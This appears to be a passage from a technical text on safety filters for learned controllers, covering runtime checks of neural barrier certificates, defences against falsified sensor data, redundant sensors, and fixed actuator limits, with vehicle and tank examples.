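Even when the dynamics are unchanged, a learned barrier function may contain errors that nobody found before deployment. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, verify such a function while the system runs. At each observation, their monitor computes a region certain to contain the system's path for a short time ahead, and a verifier checks the barrier function's conditions throughout that region. If the verifier finds a violation, the monitor gives a warning and can trigger a fail-safe response, such as the fallback input.

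The monitor saves computation by checking only the states that the system is about to visit. If verification takes 100 grid points along each axis, covering a six-dimensional space takes 10¹² points, while following a path through it takes only about 100. In practice the monitor checks a region around the path, which takes more. Henzinger and colleagues study certificates made of ReLU units, whose linear pieces are quick to check one by one. They report that the monitor detected violations with minimal overhead in a case study of a satellite rendezvous.

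The monitor must also allow for its own computing time. If it observes the system every ε seconds and the fail-safe response needs h seconds, each check must finish within ε seconds and cover the next 2ε + h seconds. The check may take up to ε seconds, and its result must stay valid for another ε seconds, until the next check finishes. For a car that needs 3.3 seconds to stop and is checked ten times per second, each check must cover about the next 3.5 seconds.

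The monitor doesn't need access to the controller, but it needs a model that correctly bounds where the system can go. A car with worn brakes could leave the region the monitor checked. The monitor guards against a faulty certificate, but engineers still need another way to detect changed dynamics.

### False measurements

A filter with a correct bound still works if an attacker takes over the learned controller, but not if the attacker falsifies the filter's measurements. If the true gap is 40 metres and a falsified reading gives 50, the filter allows the car to accelerate at 3.6 m/s² when it should brake at 1.9 m/s². A reading that is too short causes unnecessary braking, which doesn't risk hitting the obstacle but can be dangerous with traffic close behind.

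An interval observer detects some falsified data. Lan added constant errors to the position, velocity and acceleration that the leading car sends by radio. The observer detected all three position errors, the smallest being 5 centimetres. It detected velocity errors of 0.12 and 0.2 m/s but missed one of 0.09 m/s. It missed every acceleration error, including 2 and −3 m/s², because its predicted range already covered every acceleration the leader could produce. *DARIA* (Giraldo, Kafash and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work showing that some attacks always escape detection because they stay close to the system's expected behaviour. A detector should therefore supplement the margin in the bound, not replace it.

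The undetected acceleration errors wouldn't affect a filter that assumes the leader may brake as hard as it can at any time, since this filter never uses the leader's acceleration. In general, an attacker can't exploit a measurement that the bound doesn't use. But leaving out a measurement makes the bound stricter, as when a filter ignores the leader's speed.

Monotonicity also suggests a way to combine redundant sensors. With two independent measurements of the gap, the filter can use the shorter one. A single false sensor then can't loosen the bound, although it can still make the car brake. With three sensors, of which at most one is false, the filter can subtract each sensor's error margin from its measurement and use the middle value. At least one correct sensor's value is as long or longer, and that value can't exceed the true gap, so the middle value can't either. The false sensor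 also can't push the middle value below both correct sensors' values, so it can't make the car brake at will.

Redundancy only helps if the sensors fail independently. If the controller and the filter both rely on the same neural network to recognise obstacles, one misread image can make the controller accelerate and the filter permit it. The controller must also be unable to alter the filter's measurements or parameters, or to send commands to the actuator directly. Even without an attacker, training can steer a controller towards places where a sensor overestimates the gap, just as it can steer it towards states where a learned bound is too high.

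### Fixed limits that need no measurements

A fixed input limit uses no measurements, so false measurements can't loosen it. For example, a system might have next state 0.9x + u, inputs from 0 to 5, and the requirement x ≤ 5. If an attacker holds the input at a fixed limit c, the state rises towards 10c, so every c up to 0.5 is safe. The state-dependent bound is ū(x) = 5 − 0.9x, which falls from 5 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 5. The largest safe fixed limit, 0.5, is the lowest value of this bound, so it is the worst-corner bound for a filter that can't rule out any state in K*.

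In *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017) compute such limits for linear systems with several inputs. The exact set of states that an attacker could reach from the normal operating point with inputs inside the limits is too hard to compute. They therefore enclose it in an ellipsoid and choose the largest limits that keep the ellipsoid clear of the dangerous states. The method doesn't need monotonicity, and its limits apply equally in both directions.

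The main example is a simulated platoon of three vehicles with a desired spacing of 1 metre at 60 km/h. An attacker falsifies the commands that the vehicles compute from radio data. With acceleration limits of about 1 m/s², two vehicles collide. The method lowers the limits to about 0.17, 0.22 and 0.17 m/s², and the same attack no longer causes a collision. With these lower limits, the vehicles take longer to reach their desired speed and spacing.

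These limits apply only to commands based on radio data. Each vehicle also has an ordinary cruise controller that uses the vehicle's own distance and speed sensors, and the calculation assumes that this controller works correctly. The example therefore still depends on trusted local sensors, even though it doesn't require trusted radio data.

*DARIA* extends the idea to an attacker who can choose any value within the actuator's range at every moment, through a sensor, the controller or the actuator's commands. Giraldo and colleagues give the example of a valve that fills a tank. If an attacker can make the tank overflow with a valve that passes up to 470 litres per second but not with one that passes up to 330, the smaller valve makes the system secure. Engineers can set the limit in software or hardware, but a hardware limit is stronger because an attacker who controls the software may be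 able to change a limit stored there.

Fixed limits work only if the system settles by itself. If the next state is 1.1x + u instead of 0.9x + u, any positive limit lets an attacker drive the state up forever, as Kafash and colleagues note for unstable systems. A state-dependent bound can still keep this system safe if negative inputs are available, because it requires them when x is high. *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021) places a filter with its own dynamics in front of the machine, analyses the two together, and guarantees a bounded set of reachable states if both are stable.

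The car approaching an obstacle fails this test, because its position doesn't settle unless it brakes. Even a fixed limit of zero acceleration would let it drive into the obstacle at constant speed. A fixed limit can still reduce the harm when the measurements are false. For example, a state-dependent bound keeps a warehouse robot from colliding as long as its sensors are right, and if they are wrong, a speed limiter in its motor still caps the force of any collision.
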